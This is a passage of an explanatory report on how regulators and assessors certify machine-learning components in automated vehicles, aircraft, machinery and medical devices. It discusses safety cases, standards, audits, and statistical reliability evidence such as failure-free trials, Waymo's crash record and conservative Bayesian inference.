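Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force and cannot enter into force before about 30 January 2027. UN News reported in June that the rules would take effect in roughly a month, but the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments is dated 30 July and opens a six-month period for objections. Unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force when that period ends. The global technical regulation follows a different procedure. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, the forum's vote itself establishes the text, and each signatory then starts its own national process.

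Both texts contain few numbers. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley Austin, quotes typical requirements from the draft, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" (ADS stands for automated driving system). The draft deliberately set no quantitative performance limits. According to the forum's record of its March 2026 session, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. An earlier EU regulation on automated vehicles, also on EUR-Lex, relied mainly on performance requirements and tests, and used the manufacturer's safety documentation as a supplement.

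With fewer fixed tests, the authority has more to decide. The second column below is based on Sidley's and Inside Global Tech's accounts of the drafts, and the third lists the resulting decisions.

| Part of the rules | What the manufacturer provides | What the authority has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Processes for controlling risk from development through to use on the road, with internal and external audits | Whether the organisation is able to find and correct its own mistakes |
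| Test environments | Simulation, track tests and road tests, with reasons to trust the simulator | Whether each environment suits the claims it supports, and whether to demand more tests |
| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk | Whether the scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, and whether the residual risk is reasonable |
| In-service monitoring and reporting | Performance data and reports of safety-relevant events | Whether experience on the road still supports the safety case |

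The overall standard is that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This driver is hypothetical, so someone has to define the benchmark. A passage proposed for the guidance document that the drafters are preparing, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves this to the manufacturer, who must explain the definition. Manufacturers may use a reference driver, a set of expected behaviours or a combination, and the authority should not presume that any approach is better than another.

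The choice of reference driver can determine whether a collision counts as a failure. If a child steps into the road 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h, a reference driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and then brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared needs 16.6 metres to stop, and hits the child. A driver who reacts in half a second and brakes equally hard needs 13.8 metres and stops in time. A collision in this situation is therefore compatible with the standard if the manufacturer models the slower driver, but not if it models the faster one. Population data can inform the choice, but somebody must still decide which drivers in the data count as competent and careful.

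Trying to make assessment easier to check can also shift the guidance from whether something works to whether it exists. An early version described a manufacturer's communication channels as "effective". A proposal from July 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, removes that word and focuses on whether the channels exist. Another proposal deletes the expectation that manufacturers actively develop their staff's competence and refers instead to whether training plans exist and are kept up. An auditor can verify in minutes that a training plan exists, but needs judgement to assess whether staff are competent, which matters more for safety.

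Manufacturers may have to apply for approval before the guidance is final. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, about two months after Regulation No. 185 could enter into force. The examples in the guidance will not be compulsory. Under another proposal, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers must tailor each safety case to its system, and authorities must assess each case on its own merits. A shuttle and a motorway truck therefore need not go through the same tests, but an authority cannot simply compare a new case with one it has already accepted.

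A British government paper from September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, identifies requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. Another paper, written with Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, considers approving a driving system separately from the vehicle that carries it, so that authorities could avoid repeating the same assessment for every model. But the supplier might withhold information from the vehicle maker, and legal responsibility could become unclear. Separate approval is also technically difficult because a system's safety can depend on the vehicle. The stop-sign detector's limits, for example, were safe only with a particular car's brakes and speed.

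Japan has raised concerns about end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions. Its paper lists three difficulties: seeing why such a system acted as it did, reproducing a failure, and finding the cause of an accident. The safety case is also harder to divide up. A developer can set a limit on missed stop signs when a separate detector reports them, but an end-to-end model may produce no such report to count. Even so, a later Japanese summary of government and industry views, available on GlobalAutoRegs, found general agreement that the existing rules apply to these systems and should not treat them as a special case.

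Countries will apply the rules in different ways. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not turn the UN text into federal regulation. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety rule for automated driving is in force. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and will take comments until at least July 2027. China published a mandatory standard for conditional and high automation on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it will apply to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. Britain will fit the UN rules into its Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Gardner (2026) explains in *UN automated driving regulation* that the Act adds national authorisation, licensing and checks on vehicles in use.

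### Aviation: levels of help to the crew

European aviation is at an earlier stage. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has sought comment on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. They respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's 2024 AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The act directs the EU to take those requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, but doesn't impose them directly on aircraft.

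EASA sorts AI systems by how they share work with people. At Level 1 the system assists a person by improving what they perceive or supporting a decision they make. At Level 2 the person and the system work as a team. The system may take some decisions and actions itself, while the person monitors it and can override it. Level 3 is advanced automation, with little or no human supervision. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general specifications in the rules for particular areas of aviation.

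The diversion assistant belongs at Level 1 if it only recommends an airport. If it also enters the new route into the flight computer unless the crew object, it moves towards Level 2, even if the network is the same. The crew then have to notice a wrong decision instead of making the decision themselves. Evidence that pilots choose well from a list of airports would not show that they notice a bad route already in the flight computer. An assessor who relies on the crew to compensate for the network's errors therefore needs evidence about crews using the assistant at that level.

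EASA has limited its proposal to these two levels, so it is starting with systems where a person remains available to catch errors. The UN road rules also cover vehicles with nobody on board to do so, and a safety case for such a vehicle must rely more on evidence about the driving system.

### Machinery, medical devices and the EU AI Act

Factory machines come under the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027. The manufacturer can carry out the conformity assessment itself for most machines, but not for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, or for machines with such systems built in. For these, a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a government, must take part. The wording leaves room for dispute over a network whose weights stay fixed after release, because its behaviour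 came from training but no longer evolves. Whoever classifies the product therefore decides, in effect, whether a notified body will examine it.

The regulation also requires that, in operation, the control system of a self-evolving machine must keep it within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. A robot arm that moves faster than a worker can react needs its physical limits for safety, because the worker would correct it too late.

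The AI Act as passed in 2024 also treats a learned safety component as high-risk if the law on the product requires outside assessment. This covers many medical devices, probably including the scan reader. Article 14, on oversight in operation, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But a doctor who knows about automation bias may still accept a wrong mark at the end of a long shift, so a safety case that depends on the doctor needs a measurement of how often the doctor catches errors.

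The 2024 text set 2 August 2027 as the date for these product-related requirements. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the act that would postpone the requirements to 2 August 2028 at the latest. According to a news headline beside ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the Omnibus has entered into force, so the dates in the original act are no longer reliable.

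### Two standards and an outside audit

Laws such as these leave much of the technical detail to standards. ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It supplements two older standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers hazards from functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. A pedestrian detector that misses a child in fog has usually not malfunctioned, so engineers needed more than ISO 26262. ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on safety requirements, data, training, testing and monitoring for the learned component, and calls for an assurance argument that ties the results together.

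UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL, covers whole autonomous products that operate without a human supervisor. It requires a safety case and lists many topics that the case must address or give a reason for leaving out. It sets no pass mark for driving performance and prescribes no particular test, so the developer has to argue that the product is safe and the assessor has to judge that argument. The lists make it less likely that a topic is forgotten, but the assessor must still decide whether the developer's reason for leaving one out is good.

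Edge Case, an engineering firm that specialises in the safety of autonomous systems, spent three months reviewing the safety case of Aurora, an American company that runs driverless freight trucks between Dallas and Houston. According to TruckNews' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora’s autonomous trucking safety case*, which relays the companies' account, the reviewers examined the overall structure and a representative sample of the evidence. They compared the documents with UL 4600, ISO 26262, NHTSA guidance and a framework from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. They found the case "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained".

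That finding covers the quality of the safety case but not whether the trucks' residual risk is acceptable, which an approval authority would have to decide under Regulation No. 185. Aurora's chief safety officer went further and said the audit had confirmed the strong foundation of the company's technology.

Auditors normally check only a sample of the evidence, because nobody can reread years of test records in three months. A clean result therefore doesn't rule out serious flaws. Suppose a safety case cites 100 pieces of evidence, five of which have serious flaws, and an auditor picks 20 at random. The chance that the sample includes none of the flawed items is about 32%. An experienced auditor improves these odds by using judgement to choose the items on which the most important claims depend. A later section covers how often reviewers notice flaws in the items they do read.

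Aurora disclosed that its chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board, and said that he had no part in selecting the project or in reviewing or influencing the findings. The disclosure helps readers weigh the result, but a regulator would not normally accept an assessor with such a tie to the applicant. The audit still gave Aurora's case outside scrutiny that no federal rule required. In October 2025, the same industry consortium published a method for reviews of this kind, with criteria and examples meant to make them repeatable (AVSC, 2025).

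### Safety cases inside an AI company

Developers of general-purpose AI models have begun to use safety cases for their own decisions. A company might write one before it lets its own staff use a new model, because a model that can act as an agent on the company's computers can do damage before any customer has access to it. When a company reviews its own safety cases, it is both author and assessor, so the review lacks the independence that DO-178C requires for some checks on critical aircraft software.

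The company's safety case might also rely on oversight during operation. Suppose staff can order the model to halt, and its output then stops within half a minute. A software agent can take many actions in that time, and more before anyone gives the order, so the safety case also needs evidence about how soon someone will notice a problem and how much harm the agent could do by then.

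## Why the argument rests on judgement, premise by premise

The UN road rules, UL 4600 and the AI companies' internal reviews all leave the final verdict on a safety case to somebody's judgement. Perhaps this is only because the methods are young, and a later edition of the rules could replace the judgement with a pass mark. The argument that the reasons go deeper has five premises:

1. A safety case makes a claim about harm in an open environment, not about a score on a data set.
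2. A learned component has no complete specification to check it against.
3. Evidence about the component is partial, so somebody must argue that it is relevant.
4. No accepted procedure turns that evidence into a verdict of "enough".
5. Which residual risk is acceptable is a decision for people who answer for it.

The conclusion is that certification needs human judgement in assessment. Whether anyone should also supervise the system in use is a separate question. Premises 3 and 4 depend on how good current methods are, which later sections examine.

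### Harm in an open environment

A score of 99% measures performance on the images in one test set, but the top claim of a safety case is about people on a road, where nobody can list everything that might happen. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, call this an open context: nobody can describe the environment fully enough to define the right behaviour for every set of conditions, and the environment keeps changing after release. They cite a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that took a rare combination of a white truck, a brightly lit sky behind it, the truck's height and its angle to the car. Each of these is ordinary. If each occurred independently in one encounter in 20, all four would coincide once in 160,000 encounters, and a data set of 100,000 encounters would more likely than not contain no example.

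A score also doesn't measure the consequences of an error. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, distinguish "safe AI" from "safe use of AI" and urge regulators to look at the deployed system in its application. Once engineers know what a system is for, they can identify its hazards, estimate how bad each would be, and work out how dependable the system has to be. They cannot do this for a model on its own. General-purpose language models are hard to assess this way because people use them for almost any desk work. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that correctness is then hard to specify, and that harm may come from the model's capabilities rather than its mistakes.

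Developers can make the environment less open, for example by fencing the airport shuttle's service road. For public roads, some developers collect so many driving scenarios that the collection starts to work like a complete list. Rueß and Burton compare the result to a "digital rail", but they point out that it takes enormous resources and that nobody knows how to tell when the collection is big enough. Developers also commonly add a dedicated function or operating mode for each new gap. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that this makes the vehicle steadily more complex and less flexible, and that there are always more rare situations to handle.

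### What "detect pedestrians" leaves out

Even a seemingly clear instruction like "detect pedestrians" leaves a specification gap between what people want and what they have written down or encoded in data and metrics. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes the dictionary definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot", which, read literally, excludes anyone in a wheelchair. "Person" is closer to the intent, but the white paper still describes an unambiguous definition as an open issue.

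A camera in a shopping street might record a window reflecting a woman on the opposite pavement, a bronze statue by the kerb, and a man in a dinosaur costume handing out leaflets. Annotators can decide how to label the statue and the man from the word "person", but they need a further instruction on whether to draw a box around the reflection. If they box reflections, the car may brake hard for one and be hit from behind. If nobody thought of costumes, the data may contain none, and the car may not stop for the man.

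Requiring that the car never hit a solid object doesn't remove the need for the word. That requirement handles the reflection and a statue that has fallen into the road, but not a child standing at the kerb who, unlike a statue, may step out. A car that can't tell the two apart must either crawl past every statue or pass children at full speed.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) cites evidence that rules can only partly define human categories like "pedestrian", and that people also need examples. But a training set is a poor substitute for a specification because it covers only its own members, whereas a specification covers every possible input, including those nobody has thought of. Agreement with the training set is also weak evidence that the network is correct, because training adjusted the network to produce that agreement.

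Salay and Czarnecki also estimated the effect of the loss under ISO 26262. They checked which of the standard's recommended verification and testing methods could still be used, giving more weight to the highly recommended ones.

| Situation | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but engineers can interpret the component | 50% | 52% |
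| A specification, but engineers cannot interpret the component | 26% | 97% |

A specification would therefore make nearly all the testing methods usable again, but most of the verification methods, such as inspections and walkthroughs, also need a component that people can read.

Even carefully written requirements leave gaps. As an example, Hawkins and colleagues translate "identify a pedestrian" into a requirement that every bounding box a network produces be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. A detector that never draws a box meets this requirement, and so does one that boxes only people's feet. Other requirements have to rule out these detectors, and somebody has to notice if those requirements are missing. One of the requirements Borg and colleagues wrote for SMIRK is to reject false positives that do not resemble the training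 data. A lifelike statue resembles the training data, so the requirement doesn't cover it. The construction worker was the opposite case, a real pedestrian who did not resemble the data.

More detailed specifications would help. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) proposes listing what the system has to perceive about a pedestrian, such as pose, movement and activity, and what makes this harder, such as poor light, clothing or a crowd. The specification would then set a detection range and a limit on uncertainty for each driving situation. Those limits depend on the crash risk that a wrong perception would cause and on a decision about whether that risk is reasonable.

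### Tasks with a specification, and drivers without one

Premise 2 is false for some learned components. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks described earlier reproduce a table, and engineers can compare the two entry by entry. Somebody still has to judge whether the table gives good advice. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who observed that one can prove only that a program satisfies its formal specification. Whether the specification does something useful is "not susceptible to mathematical argument". But this is equally true of conventional software, so it doesn't make premise 2 true. For narrow tasks like this one, the network requires little judgement beyond what aviation authorities already exercise. The premise holds for tasks like perception, where engineers used a network because they lacked a specification.

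Engineers can sometimes avoid specifying the network by guarding it. In what Rueß and Burton call a Simplex architecture, a monitor checks each action the network proposes and switches to a simpler, conventional controller if the action would be unsafe. Only the monitor, the switch and the simple controller then need full assurance. This suits a drone that must stay inside a marked area, because conventional software can check a position against a boundary. But a monitor for the car would have to detect people in the road, which is the network's job. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a monitor for perception may itself need machine learning, and ask that it be diverse from the component it guards.

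Another objection is that society licenses human drivers without any specification of a pedestrian. A British driving test lasts about 40 minutes, and no examiner checks whether the candidate recognises people in costumes. A wrong approval does more harm with a network, however, because its mistakes are copied into every car. Approving a bad network can put 100,000 bad drivers on the road, rather than the one an examiner adds by passing a bad candidate. Copying alone does not increase the total number of crashes, since 100,000 cars that each cause a crash once in a million miles cause as many as 100,000 people who do the same.

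A better reply is that the examiner can rely on knowledge about drivers in general. Every candidate has spent at least 17 years recognising people, and governments hold accident records for millions of earlier drivers who passed much the same test. No comparable population exists for a new network. This reply gets weaker as automated vehicles build up records, though after each retraining the old record may no longer apply. The objection is therefore partly right, because an authority can reasonably accept a driver, or a network, without a complete specification. The authority must then judge whether the record it relies on is relevant, which is premise 3.

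On premise 4, *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) reports that the industry has no consensus on which methods are sufficient for evaluating a network in a safety-critical setting. The level of residual risk that a safety case actually argues for often depends on expert judgement.

### Deciding which risk is acceptable

Even if a laboratory could predict with certainty that a driving system would kill 70 people a year in some country, somebody would still have to decide whether to allow it. A risk acceptance criterion is a rule for making this decision, chosen before the results are known. Choosing it early stops the developer from fitting the limit to the result. SMIRK passed one of its requirements only under a looser limit than the one in the specification, and an assessor applying the written criterion would have had grounds to fail it.

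One common criterion is that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. Apart from the choice of driver, discussed earlier, this leaves open whose safety counts. Suppose that such drivers would kill 100 people a year in the same traffic, 80 in vehicles and 20 on foot, while the new system would kill 40 in vehicles and 30 on foot. The system would cause 30 fewer deaths in total but 50% more among pedestrians, who would bear the extra risk without getting a ride. An authority could require an improvement for every group, but it would then reject a system that saves 30 lives a year. The criterion also doesn't specify how to weigh serious injuries against deaths, or how large a margin to require when the estimates are uncertain.

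Another criterion, the British test from the Coal Board case, is that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. Suppose a second sensor would cost £500 a car, or £5 million for a fleet of 10,000, and would prevent one death over the life of the fleet. If the analysts value preventing a death at £2 million, the cost is two and a half times the benefit. The operator may leave the sensor out only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and British law doesn't specify what ratio counts as gross disproportion. If the sensor's price later falls to £100, leaving it out becomes hard to defend.

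This criterion isn't enough by itself, because a developer might do everything reasonably practicable and still have a car that ignores one stop sign in 200. Regulators therefore combine the criterion with an upper limit, which somebody also has to choose, and treat any risk above it as intolerable whatever it would cost to reduce.

Premise 5 is that those who choose must be accountable people. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which follows American defence policy, defines an assurance claim as a statement in which the relevant stakeholders must have sufficient confidence. That definition makes premise 5 true, but only because it already includes people. Ghanem (2026) says in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that current governance instruments do not permit anyone to delegate accountability to a machine, but this is a legal reason, and laws can change.

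The stronger reason is that the people who bear the risk, such as pedestrians, have not agreed to the extra ten deaths. They need a decision-maker who must give reasons, and whom a court can overrule and voters can remove. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), about AI in public services, says an organisation must settle how others can challenge an assessment, as well as which properties matter, what variation is acceptable and who does the assessment.

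Premise 5 gives a reason for people to make the decision, but their signature does not guarantee that they will make it well. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) generalises a principle of British nuclear regulation that decision makers should understand the risks well enough to make a valid decision and accept responsibility for it. Bloomfield warns of the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand a complex system until they have to explain it step by step.

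### Assurance 2.0: separating the logic from the judgement

If some judgement is unavoidable, it helps to know where it enters. In many safety cases the steps are inductive, meaning the subclaims make the claim above them more likely but don't guarantee it. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes making the steps deductive wherever possible, so that a claim must be true if everything directly below it is true. When the subclaims don't guarantee the claim, the safety case's writer adds a side claim to close the gap or openly marks it as unfilled.

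Their short example concerns software tests. Applied to the airport shuttle, it looks like this:

| Label | Role | Text |
|---|---|---|
| C | claim | The track tests are sound |
| S1 | subclaim | The test oracle, which decides whether each run was a pass, is sound |
| S2 | subclaim | The test procedure is sound |
| S3 | subclaim | The tested software is the software in the shuttle |
| W | side claim | Nothing else could make the tests unsound |

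Adding W changes the step from an inductive one to one of the form "if W, S1, S2 and S3 are all true, then C is true". Suppose a reviewer discovers that the developers trained the network on video from the same track. The tests could then be far too easy, even if the oracle, the procedure and the software are exactly as described. In an inductive argument, the reviewer could say only that the support for C looks weaker. Here the discovery shows that W is false, so the authors must add a subclaim that the training data include nothing from the test track, and find evidence for it.

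Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. Assurance 2.0 allows so few kinds of step that its supporting software, Clarissa/ASCE, can check validity from the shape of the diagram. The software checks that everything connects to a single top claim and that every branch ends in something permitted, such as evidence or a declared assumption. It does not interpret the sentences in the boxes, so replacing them with unrelated ones would not change the result. People must judge whether the premises are true. Bloomfield and Rushby treat each reasoning step as a premise too, which a reviewer must believe on the basis of its written justification.

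A safety case uses evidence in two stages. Its author first claims something measured, then uses a theory to infer something useful from it. In another example, the measured claim is that a system "passed N tests", the useful claim is that it rarely fails, and the mathematics of random testing connects the two. But almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures in between, so the measured claim has to become "N successive tests without failure, and no other failures". A side claim must also state that the theory's assumptions hold, for instance that the tests resemble real use.

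| Part of the argument | What software can check | What people must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | One top claim, no loose ends | Whether the top claim is the right one |
| Reasoning step | Its permitted form | Whether the subclaims and side claim guarantee the claim |
| Side claim | That it has support or is a declared assumption | Whether it is true |
| Evidence | That the author has attached it | What it measures, and whether that is useful |
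| Defeater | Which claims it puts in doubt | Whether the doubt is justified, and whether any that remains matters |

The main gain is that a vague worry becomes a claim that somebody can challenge. Sometimes the claim can be settled without judgement. The stop-sign example left out the side claim that a detector with the required average precision also finds enough of the signs. That claim is mathematical, and the counterexample given earlier refutes it.

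The gain is smaller for other side claims. An argument over hazards needs the side claim that the list of hazards and their combinations is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby would accept evidence that a team diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. That evidence supports the claim that the team worked properly, but a diligent team can still miss a hazard. The step that uses the side claim is now deductive because the uncertain inference has moved into the support for that claim.

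Learned components also fit the approach badly. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote the 2024 paper mainly for traditional systems, and they expect near-complete understanding of how the system works. No one has that for a large vision network. They advise treating such a component as an untrusted black box and basing the argument mainly on the checks around it. In 2020 they reported using the ideas with some success in training engineers and managers, and in research projects with regulators and industry.

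### Needed today, or needed in principle

Better tools could weaken premises 3 and 4 the most. Stronger proofs, more relevant tests and an agreed procedure for weighing them are all possible in principle, and where they exist the assessor has less to decide. No tool can weaken premise 1, because safety is about harm in the world, but a developer can restrict the system to a smaller and simpler part of the world.

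The missing specification is a mixed case. Rueß and Burton outline a way to derive one from the safety of the whole vehicle. Let *S* be the set of safe situations. The network turns the situation *x* into a picture of the surroundings, and a conventional controller turns that picture into braking and steering. Working backwards through the controller, engineers calculate the pictures that would lead it to keep the car within *S*. This set is called the weakest precondition, written wp(controller)(*S*). The requirement on the network is then

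perception(*x*) ∈ wp(controller)(*S*) for every *x* in *S*.

The formula has no term for pedestrians, so the network may mistake a statue for a person as long as the controller responds safely. But the acceptable pictures must depend on the true situation, because "the road ahead is empty" is a safe picture only when the road is empty. To test the requirement, engineers therefore need some other way of knowing what was on the road, and to define *S* they have to decide how close to a person is too close. Rueß and Burton describe these as initial ideas that still need to be tried on demanding real systems. If the ideas work, people will have to decide which outcomes are safe instead of what a pedestrian is, and they are better able to judge outcomes.

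Even proving software correct would leave similar questions. Bloomfield notes that people still need to know whether the models behind the proof apply, and what to make of doubts about the proved properties and the tools. Other software could take over part of this work. Ghanem argues that different models, conventional analysers and formal proofs can independently check for the faults they cover, so not every independent check has to be a person. Ghanem leaves people with authority over the specification, accountability, and the power to halt the system as a last resort.

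Premise 5 does not depend on the other four and is enough by itself to support the conclusion. But it does not require a person to judge every case. A legislature could set numerical limits for each group of road users and let a program issue a certificate to any system that meets them. People would then exercise judgement in setting the limits and in deciding when they no longer fit. For example, if the legislature had set the limits for cars, somebody would have to notice when the program began certifying delivery robots that drive on the pavement.

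## Test results and operating records as statistical evidence

An assessor can use a statistical rule to decide when the evidence is enough. The assessor chooses the highest acceptable failure rate and a level of confidence, and a formula gives the number of trials the system must pass. The formula assumes that the trials resemble real use, that they are independent of one another, and that the system doesn't change between them. Showing that these assumptions hold takes far more work than the calculation.

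### Passing every trial

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers choose *n* large enough that a system with this failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

For small *p*, the number of trials needed without a miss is close to 3/*p*. If *p* is 5%, the formula gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, so a detector that recognises 59 stop signs out of 59 supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 5%. If the test plan allows one miss, the detector needs 93 trials. The testers have to fix the plan beforehand so that a developer can't start again after each miss.

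The 95% describes how reliably the test rejects bad detectors. If 1,000 developers each submitted a detector that misses 5% of signs, nearly 50 of the detectors would pass. The probability that a detector that passed is good also depends on how many good ones were submitted.

A lower failure rate takes far more trials to demonstrate. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile counts as a trial, *p* is 0.0000000109 and *n* is about 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published the 275-million-mile figure in 2016, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses it as the baseline for other methods.

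### Waymo's 271 million miles

One company has now driven about that far. Waymo, the robotaxi operator owned by Alphabet, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The total three months earlier was just over 220 million, according to Waymo (2026), so the fleet probably passed 275 million in July. The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

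| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row amounts to about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Chance cannot explain this gap, because even the top of the 95% confidence interval for a count of three is less than a sixth of the human figure. There were also fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, with seven against an expected 93.

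The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance, and the 275-million-mile result applies only if there were none. Waymo reports deaths only in combination with serious injuries, because it considers the mileage still too small for a statistical comparison of deaths alone.

More miles alone would not be enough, because the software has changed while the miles accumulated. The total includes the first million driverless miles, which Waymo (2023) reported in February 2023, and the company pools all its releases because smaller groups would give weaker statistics. Suppose the current release had driven only the latest 50 million miles. Human drivers would have had about ten serious-injury crashes in that distance, so a count of zero or one would still be informative. But 50 million miles without a death would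 show only that the death rate is below about six per 100 million miles, which is more than five times the human rate. Waymo uses its safety case, not the crash comparison, to approve new releases, and treats the record as a later check on the safety case.

The routes are not a random sample of driving either. Passengers' requests largely determine where the cars go, the comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas has much snow. Waymo adjusts the human benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Location matters because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day, because the public mileage figures are annual averages.

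The human baseline is also disputable. It comes from police reports, and NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo raises the injury benchmark to allow for this. Without the correction, the reduction in the last row of the table would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmark also covers everyone on the road, including drunk and distracted drivers, whereas the comparison under the UN rules is with a competent and careful driver. Waymo has a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver for its collision-avoidance tests, but nobody records how many miles such people drive, so Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for them. The record is strong evidence that these cars injure fewer people than the existing traffic on the same streets, but it does not establish whether they meet the UN standard.

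### One approach to a sign is one trial

In the earlier example, the car's camera takes about 60 frames of each stop sign as the car approaches. A detector that recognises the sign in 59 consecutive frames doesn't thereby pass the test for a 5% miss rate, because all 59 frames show the same sign, in the same light and from nearly the same direction. Ivy that hides the sign in one frame, for example, also hides it in the next.

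Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model this clustering with two numbers: *x*, the overall probability of failure, and λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. The chance of *n* passes in a row is then

(1 − *x*) × (1 − (1 − λ)*x* / (1 − *x*))ⁿ⁻¹.

If λ equals *x*, the trials are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − *x*)ⁿ. If λ is 1, the chance is 1 − *x* however large *n* is, so a thousand passes are no stronger evidence than one. For a 5% miss rate and a λ of 0.9, the detector would have to pass 559 frames instead of 59. Nobody knows λ in advance, so Salako and Zhao let the assessor state how much they doubt independence and then calculate the worst case. They warn that ignoring this doubt can make a reliability claim extremely optimistic.

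Testers can avoid most of this problem by counting each approach to a sign as one trial and picking 59 signs at random from those the car will meet. They then have to define a failed approach, for example as one where the detector has not recognised the sign by the time the car must brake. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) similarly treats each decision by a safety monitor to allow or block a car's planned manoeuvre as one trial, however many camera and laser readings go into it. Successive decisions on the same drive can still be related, so they are at best approximately independent.

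Even independent trials may test the wrong things. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, argue that a safety case must show both that the test data represent the conditions of use and that they could reveal the faults that matter. In a pedestrian detector, they identified ten internal features that respond to the lower half of the body. Each was active for 80 to 85% of pedestrians in pictures from Munich, but for at most 25% once the lower half was masked. The experiment did not measure how many people the detector missed with the lower half masked, but it gives testers a reason, which an overall score would not, to check how many people in their test set are standing behind parked cars.

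### Conservative Bayesian inference

Unlike the formula for failure-free trials, Bayesian methods take account of what engineers knew before the test. The assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and uses Bayes' theorem to update it with the results. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible rate, and few assessors could justify so much detail. When the data contain no failures, the parts of the prior that the assessor made up can determine the answer.

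Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial description of the prior. In the version that Zhao and colleagues apply to self-driving cars, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and a lower limit that no real vehicle could beat. Infinitely many priors fit these statements, and the method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim.

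Suppose the claim is that a detector misses at most 5% of signs, and that earlier evidence makes the assessor 90% confident that it misses at most 1%. For a record without misses, the worst prior puts the 90% on a miss rate of exactly 1%, the highest the belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above 5%, because an unacceptable detector is most likely to produce a clean record if it is only barely unacceptable. After *n* signs without a miss, confidence in the claim is

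θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

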